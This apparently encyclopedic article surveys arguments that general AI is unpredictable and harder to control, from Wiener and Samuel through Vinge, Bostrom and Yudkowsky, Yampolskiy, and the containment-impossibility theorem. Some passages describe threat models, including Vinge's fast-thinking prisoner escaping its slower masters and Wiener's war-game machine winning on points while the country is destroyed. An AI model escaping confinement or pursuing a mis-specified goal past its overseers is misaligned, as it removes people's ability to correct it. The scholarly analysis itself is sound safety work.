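# The unpredictability of general AI and what it means for human control

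## The argument and its origins

The unpredictability of general AI is a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from doing harm. Engineers usually keep a machine safe by predicting what it will do and designing against the dangerous cases. A system that plans better than its engineers and can act in many different settings may reach its objectives in ways they did not foresee. If so, engineers can no longer rely on much of ordinary safety practice. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a large part of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in the journal *Science*. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied in the same journal four months later, and people still give a version of his answer.

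In numbered steps the argument runs as follows.

1. A system much more inventive than people will find means to its goal that people did not foresee.
2. A general system can act in many domains, so its range of possible means is open-ended and nobody can list them beforehand.
3. Much of the control that people have over machines depends on foreseeing the means those machines will use.
4. Therefore people cannot rely with confidence on that kind of control over a general system much more inventive than they are.

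Step 4 is a claim about confidence, not a prediction that control will fail or that disaster will follow. A hospital board cannot predict where its best surgeon will cut, yet most of her patients do well. The board's trust in her must therefore rest on something other than predicting her incisions. Step 3 includes the word "much" because some ways of controlling a machine may work whatever its plan is, and the argument does not apply to those.

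Steps 1 and 2 make different points. A chess program can surprise any grandmaster, but only with chess moves, and anyone who knows the rules can list all the legal ones. Surprise becomes a problem for control when the list of possible actions is endless.

### Terms

A system's goal is the outcome that its choices tend to bring about, whether its designers specified that outcome or the system acquired it in training. A system can have a goal in this sense without consciousness or desire. A checkers program, for example, has the goal of winning because its moves tend to lead to won games. A system's means are the actions it takes to reach its goal, and a plan is a sequence of means chosen for their expected combined effect. A narrow system is competent in one restricted domain and cannot act outside it. A general system can plan and act across many domains, including in situations its designers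 never considered. These are the ends of a scale, and many real systems fall between them.

Wiener treated control as feedback: a person watches what a machine does, compares it with what he wants, and corrects the difference. For this he needs an action that can change the machine's course and information early enough to know when to take it. Wiener compared the lack of such information to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he has no sense of where his limbs are. A working off switch is therefore not enough for control, since somebody also has to know when to press it. People control a system to the extent that they can get the behaviour they want from it and correct departures in time to make a difference.

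Discussions of the subject often conflate three questions: what a system can do, what its goal is (in the sense above), and what it will do next. Samuel's checkers program shows that someone can answer the first two without being able to answer the third. Samuel knew that the program could beat him. He also knew that it played to win, because he had set it up that way. But he did not know which move it would make in a difficult position. Conversely, when a player has only one legal move, an onlooker can predict it with certainty and learn nothing about whether the player wants to win.

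Action-level prediction means saying in advance which steps a system will take, while goal-level prediction means saying what outcome it will bring about without specifying the steps. Many mistakes in this area come from assuming that a system must be predictable at both levels or at neither. For example, some people infer that a machine cannot surprise its makers because it pursues only the goals they gave it, while others infer that nobody can know anything about the outcome because the machine's moves are unpredictable.

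### The exchange in *Science*, 1960

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He first gave his paper as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. In it he entirely rejected the popular belief that machines cannot be original because nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. He thought people took comfort from this belief because it seemed to imply that a machine must always stay open to human interference. He wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that they may be both effective and dangerous for that reason.

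His evidence came from checkers. A simple game-playing machine of the period gave each possible move a score by looking at features of the resulting position, such as the balance of pieces and their mobility. In the linear case the formula is

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each *f* measures a feature and each *w* is the weight that feature carries. With fixed weights the machine plays rigidly, and an opponent soon finds tricks that work every time. A learning machine stops playing at intervals and goes back over the record of past games. It calculates which weights would have gone best with won games as opposed to lost ones, and plays on with those. According to Wiener, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

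Samuel did not dispute the facts, most of which came from his own work. In the abstract of his paper on the program, he put the learning time at 8 or 10 hours of machine play. He had supplied the rules, the goal ("a sense of direction"), and an incomplete list of features whose correct weights he did not know. The program worked out the weights itself, and they led it to make moves that Samuel would not have made.

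Wiener concluded that these machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The word "completely" keeps the claim modest. Wiener himself pointed out that the machine was clumsy in the end game, and it could take into account only the features on its list. Its maker could not fully anticipate its play, and the result was a lost game of checkers. This is good evidence for step 1 but no evidence for step 2, since the machine could do nothing but play checkers.

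Wiener's point about delay is different, and in some respects stronger. He argued that if a machine works faster than people can follow, their criticism comes too late to matter, even if they may eventually be able to understand every element of its behaviour. In the same way, a driver can see a wall too late to brake. One of his examples is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt on a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

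A machine that acts quickly enough escapes correction whether it is clever or stupid, so the point about delay would hold even if step 1 were false. Delay also explains why people would want to predict what a machine will do. Someone who has time to watch a machine and undo its mistakes has little need to know its plans beforehand. When there is no time to do this, or the mistakes are permanent, judging the plan in advance is one of the few protections left.

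Wiener wanted human understanding of machines to grow in step with their performance, though he did not propose predicting their moves. He also wrote that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. He also imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Its makers could train it only on war games, because a real war long enough to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* recounts that Wiener had already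 warned, in a 1949 draft for *The New York Times*, that machines would do what people asked for and not what they ought to have asked for.

The most quoted passage in the paper is about slavery. A master wants his slave to be intelligent, to be useful, and also subservient, but Wiener thought the two wishes incompatible: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have managed their duller Roman owners. The analogy assumes a lot, because a Greek philosopher had purposes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and his intelligence served those. Samuel later denied that a machine has any purposes apart from the ones people give it.

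Samuel's reply appeared on 16 September 1960. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also supplied. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he added, must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as their machines.

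Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune* magazine, reported Samuel's explanation of how a checkers program can beat the man who wrote it when it contains only what he put there. The program has no technique that is unknown to people. It wins because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This explains the wins without magic, but it also supports Wiener's point about delay, because nobody can check a move before it happens if the checking takes years.

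Samuel told Burck that programs would come to modify their own rules, and the way they modify those rules, and that machines would design more powerful machines. But he held that somebody must first show the machine how to do each of these things. This would require people to understand more than they did before, so their control would grow with their understanding. He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of its makers. He thought that building a reasonable facsimile of the brain's wiring was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

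That exception has turned out to be a weakness in his position. Burck described an early machine of this kind, psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, in which successful responses strengthened the connections between artificial neurons. He also noted that some of the brain's functions could probably be performed with far fewer cells than the brain has. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks of the same family, and nobody had to copy a brain to build them. Their developers train them without first understanding how they will do what they learn to do, which Samuel thought was impossible. His own program was already a step in this direction, since he had never specified its weights.

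His dilemma about magic and free will did not convince everyone at the time either. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, accepted the second option and held that people are no more and no less determinate than computers. Burck reported that they expected a machine to produce "effective surprise" once it had a very large program written by many people working independently, a rich environment to draw on, and the ability to modify itself from experience. On their account, a machine can be fully determined by its program and inputs and still surprise the people who wrote the program.

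Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he did not change his mind. Nearly twenty years later, in comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's late writings an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. Samuel preferred Wiener's view from the early 1950s, that the dangers of the machine came from human stupidity and not from any independent will. In one of his drafts, Samuel complained about people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings". But Wiener had not really stopped blaming people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he attributed the danger of machines getting the upper hand to "intellectual laziness".

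Wiener and Samuel disagreed largely because they were answering different questions. Wiener was mainly concerned with what a machine will do next and whether anyone can know it in time, while Samuel was concerned with what it is trying to do and where that goal comes from. Both were right about Samuel's checkers program, since its moves were unforeseen but its goal came from Samuel. Today, some people similarly stress that a capable system's methods are unpredictable, while others reply that its goals, and therefore its results, need not be. Wiener and Samuel did directly disagree about whether a programmer's specification matches his wishes. Samuel wrote as if it did, but Wiener thought the two could differ without anybody noticing until the machine had finished.

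### Vinge and the limits of extrapolation

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, came to the problem through his failure to write a story. His "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, appeared in *Analog* magazine in March 1966. In *True Names... and Other Dangers*, a 1987 collection that reprinted it, Vinge recalled that he never wrote the important sequel, about the first amplified human. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge had extrapolated a technology straightforwardly and arrived at a character whose thoughts he could not imagine.

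In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) later generalised the experience, reporting that writers of technically careful science fiction increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set unimaginable developments millions of years away, but now their most diligent extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. He used the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and the old models of the world stop working. The claim that one cannot, in general, predict exactly what a smarter agent will do is now called Vinge's principle.

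Novelists struggle to write characters cleverer than themselves because fiction requires specific actions, such as what a character says or how she performs a trick. These actions are the first thing an author becomes unable to predict, but the outcome may still be predictable. An author who cannot work out how a brilliant general wins a battle can still write that he wins it. Vinge tended to speak as though nothing could be predicted once machines surpassed human intelligence, but he made several forecasts about that period himself. For instance, he predicted that competition would favour machines without built-in restraints, because any rules strict enough to be effective would also make a machine less able than its rivals.

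Vinge's case against confinement repeats Wiener's point about delay and adds numbers. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of its own time, he argues, the prisoner would surely find a way out. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's planning takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. The prisoner's mind is faster than the masters' but no better, a condition Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity", a difference in the quality of thought, would matter far more, and doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. Step 1 of the argument requires something like the strong kind, while the escape story depends on speed and on a prisoner who already wants to leave.

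### The argument for general AI

Wiener and Vinge made little of the difference between narrow and general systems, but it is central to *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for a Cambridge handbook by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They observe that the AI systems that had by then matched or beaten people had each done so in a single restricted domain. The hazards of such a system are fairly easy to envisage. People who design a nuclear reactor go through the events that could occur inside it, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and make sure each is survivable. A general system will meet situations that neither its designers nor its users envisaged, including some that no human has ever encountered, so its designers cannot go through every event in advance. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a qualitatively different class of problem.

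This gives a reason to believe step 2, which checkers could not, and ties that step to a specific engineering practice of the kind step 3 describes. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw a narrower conclusion than Vinge. In their view, programmers who make no mistakes may still be able to predict only that a general AI will be safe, and not what it will actually do. The qualification about safety is compatible with Samuel's side of the exchange, since it allows that people might know a system is safe without knowing what it will do. Samuel could take his program's purpose as given because he had specified it himself, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky think somebody would have to verify the purpose of a general system.

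## Why a better planner's actions cannot be fully foreseen

Samuel's checkers program and Vinge's unwritten story illustrate step 1 of the argument, in which a more inventive system finds means that people did not foresee, but they don't prove that this has to happen. Several authors have tried to prove that it does, some starting from what it means for one agent to be more intelligent than another, and others from theorems about the limits of computer programs.

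### Vinge's principle

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the reference site Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If a programmer knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position, she could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. A programmer who wants a machine to play better chess than she does must therefore give up knowing its exact moves in advance. The same reasoning applies wherever copying an agent's choices is enough to match its results. A person who cannot match the results in such a case cannot have known all the choices.

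Arbital limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and then even the most intelligent program can't find a better move than hers. Arbital also adds the words "without machine aid", because a programmer can predict a chess program's move by running a second copy on the same position, without learning anything about chess. The principle concerns only the moves, and the stronger the program, the surer the programmer can be that it will win. Arbital calls this combination of unpredictable moves and growing confidence in the outcome Vingean uncertainty.

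The same limit applies to a machine that designs a more capable successor. The machine has to approve the design without being able to predict exactly what the successor will observe, what internal state it will be in, or what it will do. The machine can at most establish general statements, such as that the successor will choose an action that meets some condition, whatever it observes.

### Yampolskiy's proof

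Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn the principle into a formal result. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. His proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

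1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then she can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. That makes her as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. Therefore nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The definition in line 4 is harmless, and line 5 follows if the rest is sound. The weak points are the inferences from predicting decisions to making them and from making them to being smart.

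A reader of Arbital's article pointed out that anyone could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and arrive at each of its moves. A clerk who did this without knowing how to play chess would predict every decision correctly and could make the same decisions at the board, but she would not be a great chess player, because all the skill is in the program. Line 3 of the proof is therefore false for her. A defender of the proof could reply that the clerk and the program together are as smart as Deep Blue. That is true, but it restricts the result to people who predict by their own insight, and the proof as written does not include that restriction.

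The clerk is also slow. If she completed one operation a second, day and night, she would need more than three years to reproduce one second of work by a machine that does a hundred million. A prediction that arrives three years after the move does not enable her to win the game, so line 2 fails as well. The proof sets no time limit. Adding one makes it more plausible, because the clerk could not finish before the machine and would no longer be a counterexample. But much of the difficulty would then come from the machine's speed, as in Wiener's point about delay, and less from the quality of its thought.

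The proof also reaches a contradiction only if a person predicts every decision correctly. Someone who predicted ninety-nine of every hundred would still be less capable than the superintelligence, without contradiction. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that unpredictability limits how well statistical prediction can do but does not prevent it from being better than random. The 2020 journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* is accordingly subtitled *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*, and the proof would not support that claim without the word "all". Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, but this does not follow, because a person may be unable to predict most of what a system will do and still know for certain that it will never do one particular thing.

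Finally, a system can be smarter than a person overall without choosing better than she does on every occasion. A beginner and a chess engine will usually choose the same move when only one is legal, or when the opponent has left a queen undefended. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that people can check the source code of a fixed noughts-and-crosses program and control it completely. He sets such cases aside to analyse the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. This is a reasonable choice in assessing risk, but a proof about the worst case does not apply to every system that outperforms people at something.

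A weaker claim holds despite all of these objections. If a system reliably gets better results at some task than a person could, and copying its choices would be enough to get those results, then that person cannot predict all of its choices by unaided thought in the time available. Otherwise, she could copy them and do equally well.

The weaker claim also implies that if she consistently does worse than the system, she must be mispredicting some of the choices that give it an advantage, though not necessarily many. A strong player might foresee thirty-nine of a program's forty moves and lose because of the fortieth. People can sometimes also rule out actions without knowing which one the system will take. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes among the critics of unpredictability, suggested using the laws of physics to do this.

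### How errors compound over a long plan

Even a modest error rate makes it hard to foresee a long plan in full. If a person guesses each step correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, her chance of guessing all *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of guessing each step | Chance of guessing a 10-step plan in full | Chance of guessing a 40-step plan in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | about 1 in 750 million |
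| 0.95 | 60% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 67% |

If she has a 0.6 probability of predicting each step correctly, she gets 24 of the 40 steps right on average but foresees the whole plan only about once in 750 million tries. For an even chance of doing so, she would have to be right about 98.3% of the time at each step.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent, which is false for real plans because their steps serve a common purpose. Suppose the person grasps the system's strategy 60% of the time and then guesses every step correctly, but otherwise guesses none. Her accuracy at each step is still 0.6, but so is her chance of foreseeing the whole plan. If she instead always recognises the routine steps and always misses the clever one, she never foresees the whole plan, however high her average accuracy. The table therefore gives the result for one simple case.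 For a real planner, someone would have to find out whether people's errors cluster in a few plans or spread across all of them.

How well a person can predict a plan also depends on whether she must do so before it begins. If she sees each step before predicting the next, she can correct her mistakes as she goes, so they do not accumulate. She cannot make these corrections when she has to approve the whole plan in advance.

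### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy proposes to measure how unpredictable a system is by means of Bayesian surprise, a quantity from research on human attention. Rarity alone is a poor measure of surprise. A machine that displays a random number between 1 and 1,024 shows something improbable every time, but nobody who knows how it works is surprised by any particular number. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, hold that an observation surprises people only if it substantially changes their beliefs, however rare it is. Baldi and Itti (2009), in *Of Bits and Wows*, measure the change by the relative entropy between an observer's beliefs before and after the observation. For a set of hypotheses *h* and an observation *d*, the surprise is

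S = Σ P(*h*|*d*) log₂ [P(*h*|*d*) / P(*h*)]

where P(*h*) is the probability that the observer gave to a hypothesis beforehand, P(*h*|*d*) is the probability she gives to it afterwards, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

Suppose someone watching a chess program thinks there is a 90% chance that it is trying to win pawns and a 10% chance that it is preparing an attack on the king. The program then sacrifices a knight, a move she thinks is 36 times as likely if it is preparing an attack. By Bayes' theorem, her probabilities become 20% for pawns and 80% for the attack. The surprise is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1), or about 2 bits. For the random-number machine, the surprise is zero because the numbers don't change her beliefs about the machine. The formula thus separates noise from the kind of unpredictability in Vinge's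 principle, where a move makes sense once the observer has seen its purpose.

Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. He gives no measurements to support this, and the formula gives some reason to doubt it. A complete beginner has no firm expectations about a grandmaster's play, so a brilliant sacrifice may change her beliefs less than those of an expert who was sure it was unsound. The formula also has a more serious limitation, because Bayes' theorem only moves probability among hypotheses the observer already has and so cannot account for a strategy she never considered. People's inability to hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind is called cognitive uncontainability, and because of it an observer may show very little surprise by this measure until such a strategy succeeds.

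### What the computability theorems rule out

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve given unlimited time and memory. Its best-known negative result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input.

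The proof starts by supposing that such a procedure, H, exists. We can then write a program D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. If the result is yes, D loops forever, and if it is no, D halts. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if H has classified this run as halting, and halts if H has classified it as looping. H is wrong either way, so it cannot be such a procedure.

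Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. He proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no general method can establish whether an arbitrary password checker accepts exactly one password, or whether two arbitrary programs halt on the same inputs. The theorem does not apply to facts about a program's text, such as its number of lines, which anyone can count.

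In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They imagine a function, Harm(R, D), which determines whether running a program R on an input D, the state of the world, will harm people. A second function, Control, blocks the program if it will and lets it run otherwise. To prove that nobody can write Harm, they construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes an arbitrary program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and carries out an explicitly harmful procedure if T finishes. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts. Anyone who had Harm could therefore apply it to HaltHarm and solve the halting problem, which Turing proved cannot be solved.

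Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem. Co-author Iyad Rahwan said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that, in practice, an operator watching the containment algorithm would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped to contain the harmful AI.

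The theorem is correct, but it concerns a checker that must finish and give the right result for every possible program. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), written for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden reply that engineers want to know about particular programs. They compare the situation with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues also note that the halting result does not prevent people from predicting what some programs will do.

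Engineers can also build a checker that certifies a program only when it has found a proof of safety, and otherwise reports "unknown". Such a checker will never certify a harmful program, and neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's rules it out, but it will fail to certify some harmless programs too. Alfonseca and colleagues write that people will have to accept some positive rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This checker's errors are all on the side of caution, although it would be useless if it failed to certify anything worth running.

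The theorem also does not apply directly to physical computers, because Turing's machines have unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed memory and no outside input has a limited number of possible states, so it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. In principle, someone could wait to see which happens, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this exception does not make prediction any easier in practice.

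Alfonseca and colleagues reject the proposal to restrict attention to checkable programs. In their view, formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, works only for highly restricted classes, such as programs for scheduling trains. They expect people to want superintelligent machines for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, and they think these machines will need powerful sensors, the whole state of the world as input, and a programming language in which one can write any program. But engineers can predict what a calculator program does, even if it is written in such a language. CSER adds that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but that this does not make people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for what they choose to compute. CSER proposes designing an AI system so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines.

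The proposal is sound in theory but hard to carry out. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the theorem does not rule out checking particular systems, but they place the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe. They cite work by the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showing that a large language model with external memory can carry out any computation. Many AI systems now write and run their own code, so their developers have not adopted the restriction that CSER had in mind. CSER also concedes that programs that are predictable in principle may be too complicated for anyone to predict in practice.

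### Can an intelligent system predict itself?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer their own argument, which is meant to cover particular systems. They claim that no intelligent system can know the result of its deliberation with certainty before it has deliberated. If a fairly simple algorithm could predict whether a certain intelligent system will act safely, the system could run the algorithm on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. Their claim rules this out, so they conclude that no such algorithm exists.

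Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their argument does not cover probable predictions. People often know with high confidence what they will decide, and one of the two is fairly sure, without reflecting on it, that he will not have ice cream for dinner. It is also doubtful whether the argument works for predictions made with certainty. A judge may know that she will not take a bribe and still have to deliberate for a week about her verdict. Similarly, a safety algorithm might establish that a system will never take a certain kind of action while leaving open which of the remaining actions it will choose. The system could run the algorithm on itself and would still have to deliberate. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also assume that the algorithm must be simpler than the system. They admit that a more complex one is conceivable, but suspect that it might be a general intelligence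 that would itself need to be checked.

### The busy beaver machines

Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to illustrate how hard prediction can be. A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions, and the number of its states determines the size of the table. The busy beaver is the machine that runs longest among all those with *n* states and two symbols that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, and S(*n*) is the number of steps it takes. Anyone who knew S(*n*) could settle the halting problem for every such *n*-state machine by running it for that many steps, since a machine that was still going would never stop. The halting problem has no general solution, so no program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that even with five states there were about 40 machines that nobody had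 proved to run forever, though later work has made this example out of date.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has now settled all of those machines and proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. The mathematician Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. The proof runs 181,385,789 machines through a series of algorithms called deciders, which classify each machine as halting, non-halting or unknown. Each decider settles a large family of machines, but none works on all of them. Only 13 machines were left unclassified by every decider and needed individual proofs, including one that runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it starts to repeat itself. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, verified the whole result.

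The difficulty returns with six states. A six-state machine called Antihydra runs forever if and only if a conjecture about the following sequence is true. The sequence starts with 8, and each even number *x* is followed by 3*x*/2 and each odd number *x* by (3*x* − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The conjecture is that, however far the sequence is continued, it never contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic analysis puts the chance that Antihydra ever halts at about 5 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵, but nobody has proved that it runs forever, and Blanchard and colleagues predict that the value of S(6) will never be proved. They also warn against relying on such estimates, because a poor probabilistic model can imply that a machine is certain to halt even though it has been proved to run forever.

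People can therefore be almost certain what Antihydra will do without being able to prove it. Antihydra is also not intelligent. Its entire program is a table with twelve entries, and the difficulty comes from the arithmetic they encode. The computability theorems are not about intelligence either. They show that some programs resist prediction, whereas step 1 of the argument is that inventive planners do. The weaker version of Vinge's principle supports that claim better.

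### Irreducible systems and coarse predictions

The physicist Stephen Wolfram described a different obstacle, which he called computational irreducibility. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between, but the only way to learn the state of an irreducible system after a million steps is to compute all million steps. Yampolskiy cites this idea in support of unpredictability, though people can still run a copy of an irreducible program in advance on a faster computer if they can give it the same inputs. This works well for a chess program that receives a known position, but badly for a system that acts in the world, because nobody can supply the copy with everything the original will encounter.

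Irreducibility also concerns exact prediction, which people rarely need. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office whose air contains about 10²⁵ molecules. The path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet a thermometer on the wall gives a steady reading. Physicists use the term coarse-graining for discarding fine detail to describe a system on a larger scale.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether coarse-graining can make irreducible systems predictable. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules, which Wolfram had numbered and studied.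 Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a rule for updating the symbols. This coarse rule counted as successful only if it gave the same result as running the original automaton and then grouping its cells.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. They divided its cells into groups of three and wrote 1 for a group only if all three cells were 1. The groups then follow rule 128, under which solid stretches of 1s shrink steadily from both ends until they disappear. This makes it easy to calculate how long a large solid block will last, although the fine pattern around it remains disorderly.

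Nobody has proved whether rule 146 is irreducible. Of the 256 rules, only rule 110, which can carry out any computation, was known to be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simple coarse description of rule 110 too, but they called it trivial. Rule 110 never generates the sequence 01010, so a description that records only whether this sequence is present is blank after the first step. The result is less trivial for safety, where people often want to know that something will never happen. It shows that a system can be certain never to produce a particular pattern even when no shortcut can predict its behavior in detail.

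A coarse description is useful only if it keeps the details someone needs. An engineer who needed to know about a single cell under rule 146 would gain little from knowing how long the solid blocks last. Someone also has to find the right grouping. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched through the possible groupings for automata with very short rules. They found none that worked for the remaining 16 rules, and could not tell whether this was because they lacked computing power or because of "something deeper".

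## How generality widens the range of possible means

Even when a cellular automaton is hard to predict, it produces only rows of 0s and 1s. Deep Blue produced only chess moves. Step 2 of the argument is about systems without such a limit. Nobody can list the possible means of these systems beforehand.

### A toaster, a chess program and a general system

Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the difference with a toaster. Its designer pictures a slice of bread and how it will react to the heating element. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind, so if someone puts a cloth in the slot, the element heats it just as it would heat bread, and the cloth may catch fire. The toaster's safety depends on how well its designer anticipated what people might put in it. The engineers of a nuclear reactor work in the same way, though they anticipate many more possibilities.

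Deep Blue's programmers could not specify its moves in advance, because chess has far too many positions to store a good move for each. Instead they wrote a program that works out the consequences of moves for itself, so they could expect it to win without foreseeing its moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish a local description of behaviour, which specifies the actions themselves, from a non-local one, which specifies their distant consequences. The programmers had only a non-local description of good play.

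Bostrom and Yudkowsky use human beings as their model of a general system. People do millions of different things to feed themselves, few of which resemble anything their distant ancestors did. People have also walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors ever had to cope with a vacuum. Nobody could write a compact list of all the ways people get their daily bread, and there may likewise be no local description of good behaviour for a system that works in thousands of contexts. Its designers would have to ask for actions whose consequences do not harm people. That specification can work only if the system, unlike a toaster, predicts the consequences of what it does.

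Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this last step a change of kind. The change most likely concerns safety, since Deep Blue's programmers already relied on a non-local description of success. Someone who knew nothing about strategy could have checked each of Deep Blue's moves against the rules of chess, and a program that makes only legal moves can do nothing worse than lose. No comparable rules exist for a general system. An email or an order for chemicals may be harmless or disastrous depending on what follows from it, so the engineers need a non-local description of safety as well as of success.

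Developers who vouch for the safety of a general AI without knowing how it will act would be like an aircraft engineer who assures the public that his plane is very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this position is unenviable, but they do not see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general system that has to solve unforeseen problems.

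Human law suggests that they are right about complete descriptions but that partial ones are still useful. Speed limits and bans on theft are local rules, and they work fairly well on people, who are general planners. But legislators wrote those rules after long experience of what people do, and the law still needs offences such as negligence, which depend on the consequences a person should have foreseen. Local rules can exclude harms somebody has thought of, but step 2 is about harms nobody anticipated.

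### Rich domains

Whether anyone can list a system's possible means depends largely on the domain in which it acts. *Rich domain*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions:

1. its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to find all the best ones; and
2. what people know about how it works does not let them easily set absolute limits on what can happen in it or which goals are achievable.

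Noughts and crosses meets neither condition. It has 255,168 possible games (*255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*), and it always ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Vinge's principle therefore does not apply to it, provided the domain is also sufficiently closed, a requirement added in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*.

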